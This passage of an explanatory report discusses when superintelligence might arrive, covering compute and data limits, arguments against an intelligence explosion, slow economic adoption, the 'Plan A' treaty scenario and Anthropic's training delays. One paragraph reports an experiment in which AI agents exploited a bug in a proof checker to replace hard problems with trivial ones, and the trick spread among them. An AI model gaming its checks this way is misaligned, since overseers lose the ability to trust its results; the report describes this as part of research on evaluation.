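He reaches a similar date by estimating computing power. He expects the first AI workers to need at least as much as the brains they replace. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, all human brains perform about 10²⁵ in total. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips performed about 4 × 10²¹, equal to some four million brains. In 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ if chip prices keep falling at the present rate.

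The date depends heavily on how fast spending rises. If total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for chip sales, it would match all human brains by about 2033. If the computing power a dollar buys grew 1.5-fold a year, yearly spending would have to rise from about $100 billion to about $8 trillion. Investors would probably pay that much only if AI were already earning enormous sums.

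A shortage of money or chips would have to be severe to delay human-level AI until the 2040s. If the length of software task that AI can do reliably keeps doubling every four months, it will reach a working year in 2029. If growth in computing power halved, and algorithms also improved half as fast because researchers need computing power to test them, the doubling time would be eight months and the date would move to mid-2032. A delay to 2045 would require a doubling time of about two years.

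Developers may also run out of data, because models have been growing faster than the supply of new text worth training on. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply could run out this decade. Developers can make more data by having a model use extra computing power to improve its answers, then training the next model on the results, though naively training a model on its own output can make it worse. They can also mass-produce simulated environments to train models in. Genewein and colleagues therefore think the shortage may slow progress but not stop it.

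Kokotajlo, interviewed by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), adds that people who predicted deep learning would soon stall have a terrible record, because developers got past every barrier they named within a couple of years. He thinks the strongest remaining barrier is that models need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, but that this matters less for AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data. If he is right, a shortage of data could hold up the automation of other jobs for years while barely delaying superintelligence.

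### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The strongest form of intelligence explosion requires growth that keeps accelerating. Genewein and colleagues call this a strong assumption and cite the philosopher David Thorstad, whose *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* argues against it, partly on the grounds that good ideas become harder to find. The usual example is Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips. Sustaining it now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

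The reply is that AI researchers are much easier to multiply than human researchers. Training 18 times as many people takes decades, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months at the same cost. This answers Thorstad's point about ideas, but more researchers don't make an experiment finish sooner.

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, six of which are spent waiting for experiments. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take six weeks, so research would go only 1.7 times as fast. AI might also choose its experiments better. If it needed half as many, the project would take three weeks and go 3.3 times as fast. Some waits are harder to shorten, such as waiting for a chip factory to be built or a chemical reaction to finish.

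For similar reasons, Erdil doubts that better software alone could set off an explosion. Researchers need computing power and data as well as ideas, and many of the most important improvements in AI seem to work only in very large models, so finding and testing them would take a lot of computing power. He also thinks that a researcher's job is messier than writing code and reading results, and so not much easier to automate than other remote work. He gave about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubled. But he called his own arguments "not very strong", and thought such an explosion about as likely as not if they failed.

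METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before counts somewhat against this view. Erdil didn't expect algorithms to improve substantially faster until AI had automated much of the economy, which it has not done. If METR is right that AI caused most of the change, some acceleration has come earlier than he expected. But a doubling is still far short of the tenfold speed-up he thought unlikely, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop the acceleration from growing.

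He also questions how fast the first human-level machines would think. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but in 2025 they were less than ten times faster at jobs such as researching and writing a report. If this speed advantage keeps shrinking as the work gets harder, the first machine able to replace a scientist might be no quicker or cheaper than the scientist. The speed form of superintelligence would then come only after hardware or software improved.

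A more speculative obstacle is what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already put into words. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained on just as much text, all of it from before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If machines have to find new concepts by observing and testing the physical world, their intelligence might grow at the pace of laboratory science rather than that of computing power.

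This barrier would probably delay human-level AI only a little and would mostly affect the quality form of superintelligence. A million machines that each reason like a good scientist might still outperform a whole research field. The recent proofs in mathematics don't settle the matter, because a machine may be able to solve a famous problem by combining existing ideas faster than people can.

Developers may also find it hard to tell whether a machine is improving once it is better than the people checking it. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. An improvement loop using that checker would have rewarded cheating and stopped producing better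 mathematicians. Some of the agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, which suggests that AI could help with checking. But nobody yet knows how to build a test of general ability that still works when machines are better than people at everything it covers.

### Slow use in the economy

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations take decades to change how they work, even when the technology is ready. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible result in which AI's effects are no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt.

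This argument concerns the use of AI more than its invention. A machine that can diagnose patients might exist for fifteen years before a hospital trusts it to do so. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for long, because it is likely to fall faster than the barriers created by rules, liability and habit. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a given AI task to fall at least fourfold a year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years.

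Slow adoption could delay superintelligence indirectly, because developers need customers to pay for the next generation of chips. But AI companies don't have to wait for hospitals to adopt AI before using it themselves. Kokotajlo complains that they are automating their own jobs first, and says it would be better for the world if they automated those last. If AI research speeds up inside a few companies, superintelligence could arrive early even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that most workplaces will adopt AI slowly.

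### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

Kokotajlo, Lifland and four co-authors published the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors call the scenario, which they named Plan A, "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They expect that AI companies will probably build machines smarter than people within one to ten years, so citing the title as a forecast for 2040 misreads it.

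Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Neither country trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make, and use sales records to trace the existing ones. They then move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect. The authors estimate that this would cover 98.5% of existing chips.

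The two governments next set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it together. Companies keep training and selling models under the ceiling, and publish nearly everything about their research. In the mid-2030s, the ceiling stops rising at about the level of top human experts, a milestone the AI Futures Project calls TED-AI. Huge numbers of AIs at this level, confined to guarded data centres, then work on how to make a superintelligence safe. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the data centres built since the deal began, so neither could restart the race with far more computing power than before.

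In the Plan A scenario, AI that matches top experts arrives about five years before superintelligence, and the gap is that long only because governments enforce it. Even with this delay, change wouldn't feel slow, because economic output roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037.

The authors expect such agreements to fail eventually, so they didn't choose a much longer delay. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026. A country that hid the missing 1.5% of chips might build a dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until a university's computers were enough to build one. The 2040 date isn't a fixed deadline. Alexander says the explosion begins that year "just for narrative flow", and that people should wait until 2100 if the machines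 need that long to be sure.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors give something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Odds that low have a limited effect on a forecast. Suppose superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 without a deal and no chance with one. A 10% chance of a deal lowers the overall chance to 54%, and a 20% chance lowers it to 48%. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan.

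Critics have mostly attacked the politics. In a reply to the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that few politicians see AI and relations with China as a single problem, and that a government frightened enough to sign such a deal would probably take over the AI companies too. Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Axios in *First look* that it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

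Events since then give the plan a little support. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. That week the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. But the journal didn't call for a slowdown, and neither government has proposed anything like shared control of chips.

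Other critics think the plan controls the wrong thing. If companies must publish their research, somebody might find an algorithm that needs no large data centre, leaving inspectors with nothing to inspect. Defenders reply that most improvements in algorithms have depended on a lot of computing power, and that the plan also discourages work on new algorithms. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter on this point because it bans research that advances towards superintelligence. It also sets no target year, and keeps the restrictions until development can proceed without the dangers the treaty is meant to prevent.

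A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wanted more about what should happen if self-improvement stalls. If Erdil is right that experiments and data are bottlenecks, AI might not reach the ceiling by the mid-2030s anyway, and governments would have accepted intrusive inspections to slow progress that was already slow.

### What company delays would achieve

Anthropic has begun to slow down without a treaty, but on a far smaller scale. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he moves the start from November to January and says that no safety incident prompted the decision. He calls the delay "very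 substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's six-week postponement of one large training run hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives, though six weeks may be a lot in a race between companies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a modelled delay of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the postponement, so its staff can keep improving the methods that the run will use.

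Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimated how much each measure would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and TED-AI milestones.

| Measure | Assumption in the model | Median delay to SAR | Median delay to TED-AI |
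|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Other research continues | 2–3 days, for "dangerous capabilities" in general | Not given separately |
| 14-day wait | Applies throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait | Applies to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The waits slow progress more than the training delay does because they interrupt the feedback loop each time a better model appears. Researchers can keep working with the previous model during a wait, so it slows progress less than a complete halt of the same length. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

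All these figures are uncertain because they come from a model that had recently failed to predict how much AI was speeding up research. But even if the longest wait had five times the estimated effect, TED-AI would arrive about two years later, still before the 2040s.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. By that estimate, the United States could slow down alone for about a year at most before it fell behind. Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, because they think making superintelligence safe will take many years. Kokotajlo adds that Chinese developers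 rely heavily on American progress. If so, a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, and could last longer than the present lead suggests.

A serious accident could bring a longer delay than any company has volunteered. Genewein and colleagues think that one large, visible disaster, or a credible near miss, might make further scaling politically or legally impossible even if it remained technically possible. Military and economic rivalry would push governments to let scaling continue. The November forecasts for 2027 do not account for a delay caused by an accident.
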